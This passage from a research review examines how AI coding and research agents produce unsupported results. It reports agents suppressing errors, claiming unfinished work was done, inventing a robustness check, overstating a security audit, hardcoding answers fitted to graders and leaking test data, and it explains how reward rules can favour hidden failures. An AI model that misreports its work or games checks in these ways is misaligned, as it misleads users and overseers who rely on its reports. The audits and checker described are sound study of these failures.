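User reports contain more serious cases. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) confirmed 547 incidents from the public issue pages of AI coding tools, and found that agents unable to complete a task often suppressed errors or claimed to have finished. People file such reports when something has gone badly wrong, so the collection cannot show how often agents do this.

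### Whether training penalises crashes more than wrong output

In a post on X, Karpathy (2025) wrote that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions" and suspected that reinforcement learning was responsible. Parris has a similar hypothesis about human feedback. If people rate a crashing program lower than one that returns a wrong answer, training on their ratings will favour code that hides its failures.

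*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for the behaviour Karpathy describes. It gave eight recent models pairs of programming tasks that differed in a single fact. In some pairs, the fact ruled out a particular failure, for example because the program never made two calls at once. The models still took precautions against the impossible failure in 30% of runs on average, compared with 39% when the fact was absent. Claude Opus 5 did so in 49% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 13%. The precautions included extra checks as well as guards and fallbacks, so the figures measure excessive caution rather than concealment.

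The explanation is harder to test, but researchers have published some of the reward rules they use to train coding models. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), *SecureCodeRL* (2026) and *RLPF* (2026) score a model's attempts at programming problems. *ML-Agent* (2025) and *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) train agents to do machine learning tasks. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes the conventional rule, which rewards a program only if it passes every test.

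| Source of the rule | Reward for a crash | Reward for running with a wrong or poor result |
|---|---|---|
| *Execution-based Code Generation* | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| *SecureCodeRL* | 0.2 | 0.6 if the program prints anything |
| *RLPF* | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| *ML-Agent* | −1 | The change in the trained model's score, rescaled |
| *Reward-rate Policy Gradient* | −10 | The score of the submission |
| *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward*, conventional rule | 0 | 0 |

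The first five rules penalise crashes more because a beginner's program that runs is usually closer to a solution than one that crashes. *RLPF* uses the extra steps to guide a model that cannot yet solve the problem. But a model can also get the higher reward by catching the exception. Under the −10 rule, an agent whose training code fails could catch the error, submit the same guess for every case and receive that guess's poor score instead of the penalty.

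This should matter most on problems that are too hard for the model. Many reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at the same problem and make the model more likely to repeat those that score above average. When some attempts are correct, they score highest, and how the failures rank matters less. When every attempt is wrong, the model learns to repeat the ones that ran without crashing.

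Something similar happened in *Kevin*, where models learned to copy the reference program instead of writing their own. Smaller models sometimes put the copy inside a `try` block. When they failed to write a correct program, the copies were probably the only attempts that earned a positive reward, so training reinforced them disproportionately. The reward came from the reference program's correct output, so this case shows that training can reinforce a fallback, but it doesn't show the effect of a penalty for crashing.

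The conventional rule gives a crash and a wrong answer the same score, which is evidence against a general version of the hypothesis. None of these sources reports whether models trained under the graded rules write more broad handlers, and the companies that make the leading models do not publish their full reward rules. The rules score programs automatically, while Parris's hypothesis is about human ratings. He proposes comparing a model before and after training on human feedback, but has not yet run that experiment.

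Models may also have learned the habit from human code. In a web service, a broad exception handler can be a good choice because one user's faulty request should not stop the service for everyone else. A model that copies this style into an experiment would hide errors even if training had never rewarded this. Imitation alone would not explain why AI code swallows more exceptions than human code, but the evidence for that gap comes mainly from *AIRA*. If imitation is the main cause, a model should write these handlers about as often before reinforcement learning as after it.

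### Errors nobody would call a shortcut

Some faults need no exception and no motive. The four below are invented but ordinary, and a careful person could make any of them.

**A wrong metric formula.** The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how many flagged cases are real) and recall (how many real cases the model flags), so it stays low if either value is low. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3, it is

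2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45.

A program that takes the ordinary average of precision and recall instead reports 0.60. The two formulas give the same result when precision and recall are equal, so a quick test with equal values would pass.

**Averaging over the wrong axis.** Experiments often store scores in a grid, and the programmer has to say whether to average along the rows or down the columns:

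```python
scores = [[70, 80, 90],    # seed 1 on three datasets
          [71, 81, 91],    # seed 2
          [69, 79, 89]]    # seed 3
```

Suppose a grid of scores has one row for each of three random seeds and one column for each of three datasets. To show how much the result depends on the seed, the program should average each row, which gives 80, 81 and 79, with a standard deviation of 1. If it averages each column instead, it gets 70, 80 and 90, with a standard deviation of 10. The overall average is 80 either way, but the paper reports 80 ± 10 instead of 80 ± 1, which makes a stable method look erratic. If the same numbers had datasets in the rows and seeds in the columns, averaging the rows would make an erratic method look stable. Python raises no error, and both calculations produce three averages because there are three seeds and three datasets.

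**Dropped rows.** Suppose 100 of 1,000 bird photographs are so dark that an earlier step leaves some of their values blank. The program removes every row with a blank value, and the model labels 720 of the remaining 900 photographs correctly, so the table shows an accuracy of 80%. If the model would have labelled 40 of the dark photographs correctly, its accuracy on all 1,000 is 76%.

**Dropout left on.** Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that the model does not rely too heavily on any one part. It should be off during evaluation, and in PyTorch the programmer turns it off by calling `model.eval()`. Without that call, the model still produces outputs, but with random parts of the network switched off. The score usually drops a little and varies from one evaluation to the next.

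All of these errors look alike in the results table because it does not show the formula, the number of photographs scored or whether dropout was on. Most of the calculations also use the model's real answers, so the result tends to be close to the correct one. An accuracy of 80% could be a sound measurement, an average over the 900 easier photographs, or a value that an agent typed in.

As with the forgotten placeholder, the code may not show why an agent removed incomplete rows. The agent may have known that the score would rise, or it may have been fixing an exception that a function raised on a blank value. Even in the second case, the fix changes the experiment.

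Agents rarely discover such mistakes on their own. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested 11 models on changes to real software. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the stated tasks but anticipated only 14.8% of the related defects not included in the task descriptions. A request to "compute the F1 score" also leaves many details unspecified, including how to handle blank rows.

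*FeatureArc* (2026) had agents build software in several stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents repaired the error in 34 of the 50 stages where they did notice it, so noticing errors was a bigger obstacle for them than repairing them.

Training a model to write code that runs more reliably may leave more of these mistakes to find. *Agnostics* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve a small model's programs in OCaml, a less common programming language. The share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, while logic errors became slightly more common. *Agnostics* attributes the increase to the removal of shallow errors, which revealed deeper ones.

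## Reported numbers that do not match the runs

A paper can report a wrong number even if the code computed every result correctly, because the agent can make a mistake when it writes the results into the text. One such mistake is misattribution, which means reporting a real number from the agent's files for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Suppose the bird classifier labels 91% of the training photographs correctly and 84% of the held-out ones, and the paper gives its held-out accuracy as 91%. A search of the logs will find the 91%, but it measures accuracy on photographs the model has already seen.

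Other mismatches look the same to a reader but have different causes. If a number appears in none of the files, the agent may have invented it, or calculated it while writing the paper and never saved it. A paper can also describe work that nobody did, such as a second check of the labels, sometimes without reporting a result from it.

### How numbers get mixed up

Agents usually write the paper last, when the results folder holds many numbers. Six methods tested on four datasets with five seeds and four metrics produce 480 scores, and the folder may also contain averages, standard deviations, training logs and the results of abandoned attempts. The labels can be short and nearly identical, such as `rel_l2_mean` and `rel_l2_std`. When the model writes the paper, it may no longer have the runs in its context, so it has to work out from these labels which number belongs in which sentence.

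In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied such errors in papers from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that asks an agent to write a follow-up to a scientific paper. They thought long runs might cause more errors by leaving messier records. Papers that passed the benchmark's integrity check did come from shorter runs, with a median of 2.3 hours versus 9.2 for those that failed. But the relationship disappeared once the analysis accounted for the agent and the task, which means the slower agents were also less reliable. This is some evidence against the idea that agents forget early instructions over a long run, although hours are only a rough measure of how much text an agent has accumulated.

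### The 256 labelled claims

To find out where unsupported numbers come from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues sampled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and compared each with the agent's files. The annotators saw each number in its sentence or table, along with the three best-matching entries from the files, and could open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
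| Wrong source | The value occurs only for something else | 47 |
| Not found | No entry supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared in the files but did not belong where they were reported. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had already verified, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

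Two members of the research team labelled the claims. They agreed on 94% of the 48 claims that both labelled, after the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original answers, a quarter of the labels changed, always towards "wrong source". The study may therefore have missed some misattributed numbers.

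The wrong-source numbers fell into several patterns:

| What was mixed up | What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation from a different run |
| Model | A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The baseline's score |
| Averaging | A mean error over three seeds | One seed's value, or a different kind of error |
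| Condition | An error of 0.144 for a control | The error of another version of the model |
| Unrelated line | An overhead factor of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A configuration value |

### Why searching for the value fails

The simplest automatic check is whether the reported number appears anywhere in the agent's files. This check accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of the study's samples and 95% in another.

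Searching a large results folder for a reported number can find a match even when the number is wrong, because the folder contains almost every plausible value. With three decimal places, there are 200 possible accuracies from 0.700 to 0.899. If a folder contains 1,000 scores spread randomly over that range, fewer than 1% of the possible values will be missing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by taking 1,351 claims and making each value wrong by changing its last decimal place by seven. The search still found 88% of the altered values.

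The same crowding makes the four-in-five figure less certain. An invented number would usually match something in the files by chance, and would be labelled "wrong source" rather than "not found". The split between the two labels therefore does not measure how many of the 53 numbers the agents invented.

The patterns are better evidence. If a paper reports 0.9992 for the new method and the baseline scored exactly that on the same metric, the most likely explanation is a mix-up. A match with a timer reading is more likely to be a coincidence, in which case the source of the 1.57 is unknown. Only a few of the matches came from unrelated lines like the timer reading, so misattribution was probably common, but its exact share is unclear. Annotators could estimate how many matches are due to chance by labelling some of the altered values in the same way.

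### The claim-to-evidence checker

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It follows fixed rules and does not use a language model.

The checker first collects every number in the paper that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It records each number's surrounding text or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It then collects the numbers in the results files and logs, labeling each with its field names and file path. It skips the agent's code, notes and drafts, because a number typed there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

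The checker looks for entries that round to the claimed value. For example, an entry of 0.87487 matches 0.8749, and 0.0804 matches 8.04%. It ignores matches in long lists of raw data because a paper's summary figures rarely come from them. If no matches remain, it labels the claim "untraced".

**Context overlap.** Each remaining entry gets a score for how many words its label shares with the claim's context. If C is the set of words in the context and E the set of words in the label, the score is

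|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|).

The numerator counts the shared words, and the denominator penalises long labels that would overlap with almost anything. If a 12-word context and a four-word label share three words, there are 13 different words in total, and the score is 3 / √(13 × 12) ≈ 0.24. If they share only one, the score is 1 / √(15 × 12) ≈ 0.07. The best score has to reach 0.12.

**Decoys.** A claim can still score high by accident if the files contain many similar results with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units above and below the claim in its last decimal place. For 0.8749, these run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The checker certifies the claim only if the claimed value scores higher than every decoy. It marks claims that have a match but fail the overlap or decoy test as "unattributed".

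One paper in the study reported that a measure of entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The value matched two entries, and the better match, labeled `half_chain_entropy_bits`, scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its models. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, so a plain search would have accepted it. But the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker left the claim unattributed. The human labels were "traceable" for 0.8749 and "wrong source" for 0.1000.

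#### Accuracy and coverage

Of the 85 labelled claims that the checker certified, the annotators had judged 78 (92%) traceable. On papers that the team had set aside until the rules were final, they had judged 27 of 29 traceable. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a number came from the right result. It doesn't show that the experiment was sound, because the checker would also certify an accuracy inflated by leakage.

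The checker achieves this precision by certifying only about 23% of claims. In the set-aside papers, the annotators could trace 19 of the 31 claims that it had not certified, so treating "not certified" as "false" would be wrong more often than right.

Of 37 traceable claims that the checker missed, it found the correct entry for 13, but the overlap was slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. It missed another 18 because a different entry scored higher, and six because the decoys matched equally well. Most of the protection against misattribution comes from the context test. The decoy test added no precision on the labelled claims, but it cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

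A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, was given the same evidence as the annotators. It recognised almost all the traceable claims, more than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Of the 52 claims in the comparison sample that both accepted, 51 were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the remaining claims for human review.

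#### Differences between agents

The team also ran the checker on 99 papers, which contained 14,577 eligible numbers, or about 147 per paper. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Easier file formats probably don't explain the gap, because among claims that people could trace, the checker certified about half for both Sol and the other agents. The 76% for Astra comes from only four papers, with 113 numbers in total.

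The benchmark's judge, a language model, rated the integrity of Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as that of Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. The judge applied just two or three number-tracing criteria to each paper, so Opus 5.5 may have reported its main results carefully and the others less so. A manual review of 14 uncertified numbers found some that were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, and others that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

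### Work described but never done

The checker ignores whole numbers because most are counts or years, so it cannot detect a common mismatch in which the paper describes a slightly different experiment from the one that ran. The benchmark's judge found a paper that reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. A third paper described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied. Criteria that compared the described method with the code were not met 52% of the time, compared with 38% for criteria that traced numbers.

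Sometimes an agent reports a whole step that it never carried out. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agent systems on 100 research tasks. In one task, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro compared how two historical texts treated heredity and environment. It made up a robustness check, a second analysis meant to show that the main result does not depend on one method. In its report, the agent said it had catalogued every relevant passage, 30 in one text and 14 in the other, as a "qualitative cross-validation" of its scores.

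The code contained two lists, of 10 and 11 features, but no such catalogue. The agent itself had given each feature a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A language model could in principle compile a catalogue by reading, without code, but robustness appears in the log only where the agent was drafting the report. The agent also wrote in the report that it had coded both texts in full, although the downloads had been cut short.

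A model judge that had not compared the report with the code gave the work a perfect score of 1.0 on every dimension. An independent check that agrees with the main result makes a report look more careful. Fei and colleagues found the invented check by giving a different judge access to the logs, code and data. They note that the evidence against a false claim is often in the same folder as the report, because the agent produced both.

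In another of their cases, an agent using GPT-5 mini studied whether pruning half the connections in a small neural network would save energy. The report gave the pruned network's energy use as about 596 picojoules, but the results file listed 1,191.4 for both the pruned and original networks. The agent had halved the figure in the text, assuming that the hardware would skip the missing connections. The report mentioned this assumption, but the agent had not tested it in any run.

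Agents also exaggerate how thorough they have been in tasks other than writing research papers. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which Claude Fable 5 said it had read a program's full source code. It had not opened 59 of the 100 files, including three of the four that contained planted defects, and it reported none of the defects. A reader would reasonably have taken its claim as a sign that the program was safe.

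### Real results with a misleading account

A write-up can mislead even if all its numbers come from the right runs. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got scores from lucky reruns. The claim-to-evidence checker could have approved those scores, because the files would list them under the right method and metric.

Owen and Bye found that both write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. The agents described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little to improve the scores. They barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their reasoning showed they had built on it. Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model that had probably seen the human researchers' paper in training, tried to implement the published method but gave up after several poor results. It then presented a different change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little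 to its score.

Owen and Bye say that these descriptions of novelty were not directly untrue. Each sentence could pass a fact-check and still give the reader the wrong impression. Someone had to check every result by hand, which reduces the value of delegating research to an agent.

### Whether "fabrication" is the right word

Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that "fabrication" is often the wrong word for these failures because it implies intent and a need for detection and punishment. They see misattribution as a record-keeping problem that needs better tools, and point out that people make similar mistakes. In psychology, an automatic check of roughly 250,000 p-values found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers, and most such errors are thought to be inadvertent.

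*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "fabricated" more broadly, as *FABSCORE* does. It lists "fabricated results" among the main failures of 117 agent-written papers, and its definition would include a real score placed in the wrong row of a table.

The argument for the broader use is that both kinds of error mislead the reader. If a table credits the new method with the baseline's score, a researcher who adopts the method loses as much time as if the agent had made the number up. The misattributed score may do more harm, because it appears in the files and searching for it there won't reveal the error. It therefore makes sense to count every unsupported number, whatever its origin, when estimating how far to trust a paper.

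The distinction matters more when someone has to fix the problem, because an auditor who expects invented numbers will look for values that are missing from the files and miss nearly all the misattributed ones. "Fabrication" is also a serious accusation, and a number in the wrong row is not enough to support it.

The term "misattribution" can sound too innocent. It describes only where a number came from, and an agent could knowingly choose a flattering value from the wrong run. An auditor could investigate this by counting how often the errors favour the paper's own method. Honest mix-ups should help and hurt the method about equally often, so a large majority in its favour would suggest selection, even if the agent never planned to deceive anyone. Until an auditor has identified the source of a number, "unsupported" is the safer description.

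Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values into the paper directly from labelled results files instead of retyping them, and expect this to remove most of the misattribution they saw. Direct insertion would prevent copying errors and leave a record of where each number came from. But many agents in the benchmark already inserted numbers automatically, and a command that points to the wrong entry will insert the wrong number. Direct insertion also would not stop an agent from describing a robustness check that it never carried out.

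## How often these errors occur in papers written by AI agents

Depending on the audit, 38% to 84% of AI-written papers had at least one such error. For individual agents, the range is 5% to 100%. These rates vary partly because the agents differ and partly because the auditors counted different things.

| Study | Date | Papers | What counts against a paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
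| *MLR-Bench* | 2025 | 10 | Fabricated or invalid results | About 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | May 2026 | 117 | Numbers or settings that differ from the agent's files | 38% |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | 144 | At least one result that does not match the code or its output | 48% |
| Fei and colleagues | August 2026 | 800 | Code that differs from the described method | 72% |
| *Into the Unknown* | October 2026 | 135 | At least one failed integrity criterion | 84% |

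The *MLR-Bench* figure is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from only ten tasks, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

### Rates per claim

Chen and colleagues counted errors claim by claim, using a coding agent. The agent lists every number in a paper's tables and results section, and the label of every figure, as a separate claim. It then reads the code and any stored logs. If these don't settle a claim, it runs the experiment. It marks each claim as verified, faulty or unsettled. A claim stays unsettled if the code is missing or there is too little evidence. For a faulty claim, the agent also records whether the data, the experiment or the reported result differs from the paper.

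The agent verified 50.0% of the 6,978 claims in the 144 papers and could not settle 28.8%. The remaining 21.2% were faulty. The fault was in the experiment for 16.8% of all claims, in the reported result for 3.0% and in the data for 1.4%. Chen and colleagues call the 21.2% a fabrication rate, but it includes honest mistakes.

The study included 30 papers from each of three automated systems: The AI Scientist, FARS and MLR-Agent (the research agent that accompanied *MLR-Bench*). It also included all 27 accepted Agents4Science submissions that came with code, and a sample of 27 rejected ones.

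| Source | Year | Claims | Faulty | Unsettled | Faulty share of settled claims | Papers with a faulty claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 2024 | 1,271 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 14% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 2025 | 530 | 50.9% | 7.4% | 55% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2025 | 2,438 | 11.7% | 68.5% | 37% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 2025 | 1,387 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 64% | 81.5% |
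| FARS | 2026 | 1,352 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The true error rate for the accepted Agents4Science submissions is very uncertain because the agent left more than two-thirds of their claims unsettled. It found 11.7% of all their claims faulty, slightly less than for The AI Scientist's papers, but 37% of the claims it did settle were faulty.

The overall rate of 21.2% also depends on the mix of papers. The rejected submissions supplied a fifth of the claims but half of the faulty ones. Without them, the rate would be 13%.

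A language model sorted the faulty claims by cause:

| Where the mismatch lies | Cause | Share of that group |
|---|---|---|
| Data (99 claims) | Mock data replaces the real dataset | 64.6% |
| Data | The dataset's name is wrong or does not exist | 21.2% |
| Data | Values in the paper conflict with the data files | 14.1% |
| Experiment (1,174 claims) | Hardcoded or simulated values replace part of the experiment | 44.6% |
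| Experiment | A formula or metric gives incorrect values | 24.0% |
| Experiment | The steps or their order differ from the description | 18.8% |
| Experiment | The named model or dataset is unavailable | 3.8% |
| Experiment | A bug makes the code run incorrectly | 3.5% |
| Result (206 claims) | The number conflicts with stored logs or files | 85.9% |
| Result | The number conflicts with a new run | 10.2% |
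| Result | The number is mathematically impossible | 2.9% |

Hardcoded or simulated values account for about 520 claims, more than a third of all the faulty ones. Mock data accounts for only about 64. Each claim is labelled by its earliest fault, but this can't explain the low count for mock data, because data comes first. Wrong formulas account for another 280 claims, and since a wrong formula is often a bug, bugs are more common than their own category suggests.

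Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 Claude Code flags they checked in a sample of 30 papers, so false alarms are rare. Nobody measured how many faults the method misses, because that would require finding every fault by hand. However, Chen and colleagues also ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the same 30 papers, which allows a rough estimate. Codex flagged 337 claims, and the experts confirmed 270. If both agents divided the papers into claims in a similar way, Claude Code found at most 142 of 270 faults, or 53%. Chen and colleagues used Claude Code for the full audit because it raised fewer false alarms, so the 21.2% is probably too low.

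### Rates per paper

If each of a paper's n claims has an independent probability p of being faulty, the probability that the paper contains at least one faulty claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The papers in Chen and colleagues' audit had 48 claims on average. If each claim independently had a 1% chance of being faulty, 38% of papers with 48 claims would contain at least one fault. If the chance were 21.2%, practically all of them would.

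Only 69 of the 144 papers (48%) contained faulty claims, and those papers had about 21 each. Faults cluster because one mock dataset or one random draw in the scoring code spoils every result that depends on it. For example, half of MLR-Agent's papers had no detected fault, while the rest had about 18 faulty claims each, roughly the total number of claims in its average paper.

The claim-level rate measures how likely a given number is to be wrong, but it can count one early mistake many times. The paper-level rate is the share of papers that need a correction, and it gives one miscopied value the same weight as an invented experiment. For example, three of the 30 FARS papers contained a fault, with only about two faulty claims each. Even a single wrong number can matter. One FARS paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points where the results file had 2.2.

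*Into the Unknown* reports its main results per paper. The benchmark gives agents 15 scientific papers, nearly all by scientists with ties to US national laboratories, and asks them to write a follow-up to each in a direction the original authors proposed. The agents get the paper, its data and its code, with no time limit, and the software can relaunch them up to five times to improve their work. The instructions include the integrity rules, such as that every number must trace to a log. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, judges each submission four times on about 18 integrity criteria, and a submission that fails any criterion fails the check.

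*Into the Unknown*, by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, reports that 114 of 135 submissions from nine agents (84%) failed, but only 469 of the 2,376 individual criteria did (about 20%). The second figure is close to the 21.2% of claims in Chen and colleagues' audit, although criteria and claims are different units. The failures in *Into the Unknown* were spread over more of the papers than those in the audit, which helps explain its much higher paper-level rate.

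The strict pass rule accounts for little of the 84% failure rate. With a pass mark of 90%, which allows about one failed criterion, 31 submissions would pass instead of 21, so most of the failing papers had several problems.

Human labels from Alfaqeeh and colleagues also suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of the results reported in these papers lacked proper support, after adjusting for how the sample was drawn. The estimate comes from fewer than 20 papers.

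### What the audits count

Suppose the paper on the bird classifier says the experiment used all 6,000 photographs, but the agent loaded only 600 to save time. The program computed the paper's 20 scores correctly, and all 20 appear in the log. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, all 20 claims are faulty because the data do not match the description. *Into the Unknown* would probably record one or two failed criteria and fail the paper. A check that only compares the scores with the log would miss the mismatch.

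*Beyond the Text* (2026) presents another tool for auditing agent-written papers. Its definition of a fabricated dataset includes code that uses "a minor subset" of the data named in the audited paper, as well as settings that the audited paper describes but the code omits.

The judge in *Into the Unknown* most often found a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68). It also found 21 submissions with misleading comparisons or conclusions, 15 with misreported baselines and 2 with hardcoded results. A submission can appear in several categories. Chen and colleagues' method starts from numbers and figure labels, so it would miss many of the false claims of completed work, which can be sentences with neither, such as "we checked the labels by hand".

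In 23 submissions, or 17%, the agent had used held-out data during development. This is hard to reconcile with Alfaqeeh and colleagues' statement that criteria for overt cheating, including test-set leakage, almost never detected any cases. The benchmark's category may include tuning on the held-out score, while their statement may refer only to more blatant leaks. Both are leakage, so the 23 cases are the better measure of how often leakage occurred.

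The measured rate also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same criteria as the official judge. Opus passed 12 of them, while the official judge had passed 6. Only Opus passed 7 of the submissions, and only the official judge passed 1.

They attribute this gap to differences in judgment rather than noise, because each judge was consistent when it regraded a submission. But Opus 5.5 regraded only four of the submissions. In the benchmark's own test on 52 submissions, four runs of Opus 5.5 agreed on the integrity verdict only 69% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra, so noise may explain part of the gap.

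The rates from Fei and colleagues may also be too high because their judge, itself a language model, had to meet a quota. For each of the 800 runs, a program normally rejected the judge's analysis if it listed fewer than 28 issues, and the judge then had to find more. This encourages a judge to include doubtful cases, though human experts agreed with 85% of the failures it identified in a sample of 50 runs. The comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates because the same quota applied to every model.

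### How the assignment affects the rate

About 13.9% of the claims in The AI Scientist's papers were faulty, compared with 50.9% for MLR-Agent, even though The AI Scientist used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most likely reason is that The AI Scientist is given ready-made code and datasets, while MLR-Agent has to build its own experiment from an open-ended topic.

Agents also affect how difficult the work is by choosing what to attempt. Zhang and colleagues gave three agents the same 13 computer science topics, with three attempts at each. The guidelines required every number in the paper to match the results files and forbade invented results. For every paper, two of the researchers compared the text with the files.

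| Agent and model | Papers that do not match the files | Papers with fabricated references | Papers with underpowered experiments | Experiments planned per attempt | Hours per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% | 10.6 | 13.0 |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% | 13.2 | 4.1 |

Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them. It sometimes invented results or reported baselines it had never run. Codex planned the fewest experiments and often described its papers as pilot or feasibility studies. A small study has fewer numbers to get wrong, so part of Codex's low mismatch rate may come from its modest plans. Many of its experiments were also too small to support a firm conclusion, for example because they used only one dataset or one random seed.

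The number of experiments each agent planned only partly explains why some agents wrote more papers that did not match their files. Claude Code planned almost as many experiments as Kimi Code, but it took three times as long and had fewer than half as many mismatched papers. None of the 117 papers, including those that matched their files, met the standard of a leading conference.

An inexpensive system can also have a low error rate. FARS reportedly cost about $1,040 per paper, while the three agents in this comparison averaged about $9. The error rates of 5% for Codex and 10% for FARS, the latter found by Chen and colleagues, come from different audits, so they don't establish which system is more accurate.

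### Differences between models

*Into the Unknown* offers the most recent comparison of models on identical tasks. Each agent wrote 15 papers.

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check | Integrity criteria met | Paper and code differ | Numbers contradict the evidence | False claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 5 | 3 | 4 |
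| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table did best, but newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 5 met fewer criteria than Opus 4.8, while Opus 5.5 met far more than either. With 15 papers per agent, small differences such as 6 passes versus 4 could easily be chance. The gap between the top three agents and the rest is too large to be chance, since the other six had no passes in 90 attempts.

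GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and language models sometimes favour their own work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' regrading somewhat reduces this concern, because Claude Opus 5.5 also rated the OpenAI agents' papers as the cleanest. A paper can pass the integrity check and still be poor. Only one of the 135 submissions included everything the task required, and none met the standard set by the scientists.

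### Whether hardcoding is giving way to subtler mismatches

Hardcoded or simulated values caused more than a third of the faulty claims in Chen and colleagues' audit, and nearly all of those claims came from 2024 and 2025 papers. In *Into the Unknown*, which tested 2026 models, the judge found hardcoded results in only 2 of 135 submissions, one from Kimi K3 and one from GLM-5.3. The difference could mean that agents have stopped hardcoding results and now make subtler errors, but these figures alone don't establish this.

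These figures are not comparable. Chen and colleagues counted claims, so one hardcoded function can add dozens to their total. Their category also includes simulations that replace part of an experiment, while the benchmark's category covers only hardcoded results presented as computed. The tasks also differ. *Into the Unknown* supplies data and code and sets no time limit, which removes many of the obstacles that lead agents to invent results.

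Fei and colleagues ran a fairer test by comparing eight models on the same 100 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each invented results in 3 of their 100 runs, while Qwen3.7 Max did so in 36. The number of runs in which the code differed from the described method varied much less, from 54 for GPT-5 mini to 87 for Qwen3.7 Max. Although Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 rarely invented results, their code differed from the described method in 63 and 74 runs, respectively.

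This suggests that models learn to stop inventing results sooner than they learn to describe their code accurately. But the study compares stronger and weaker models tested at about the same time, so it cannot show a trend over time. Its categories also overlap with other kinds of invention. GPT-5 mini invented results in only 6 runs, but it cited made-up sources or used untraceable data in 61.

*Into the Unknown* includes three successive versions of Claude Opus. None produced a submission with hardcoded results, and the number of papers that differed from their code fell from 15 to 12 to 5. Subtle mismatches became rarer across these versions rather than replacing hardcoding. They can still make up a growing share of the remaining faults as their number falls.

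Recent agents still hardcode answers, especially when a task has a target score. In one of Fei and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to search for the best quantum error-correcting code design. Its script returned a stored answer by default and ran the search only if someone turned on a setting that the grader never used. Overall, the judge found leakage or code fitted to the grader in 81 of the 800 runs.

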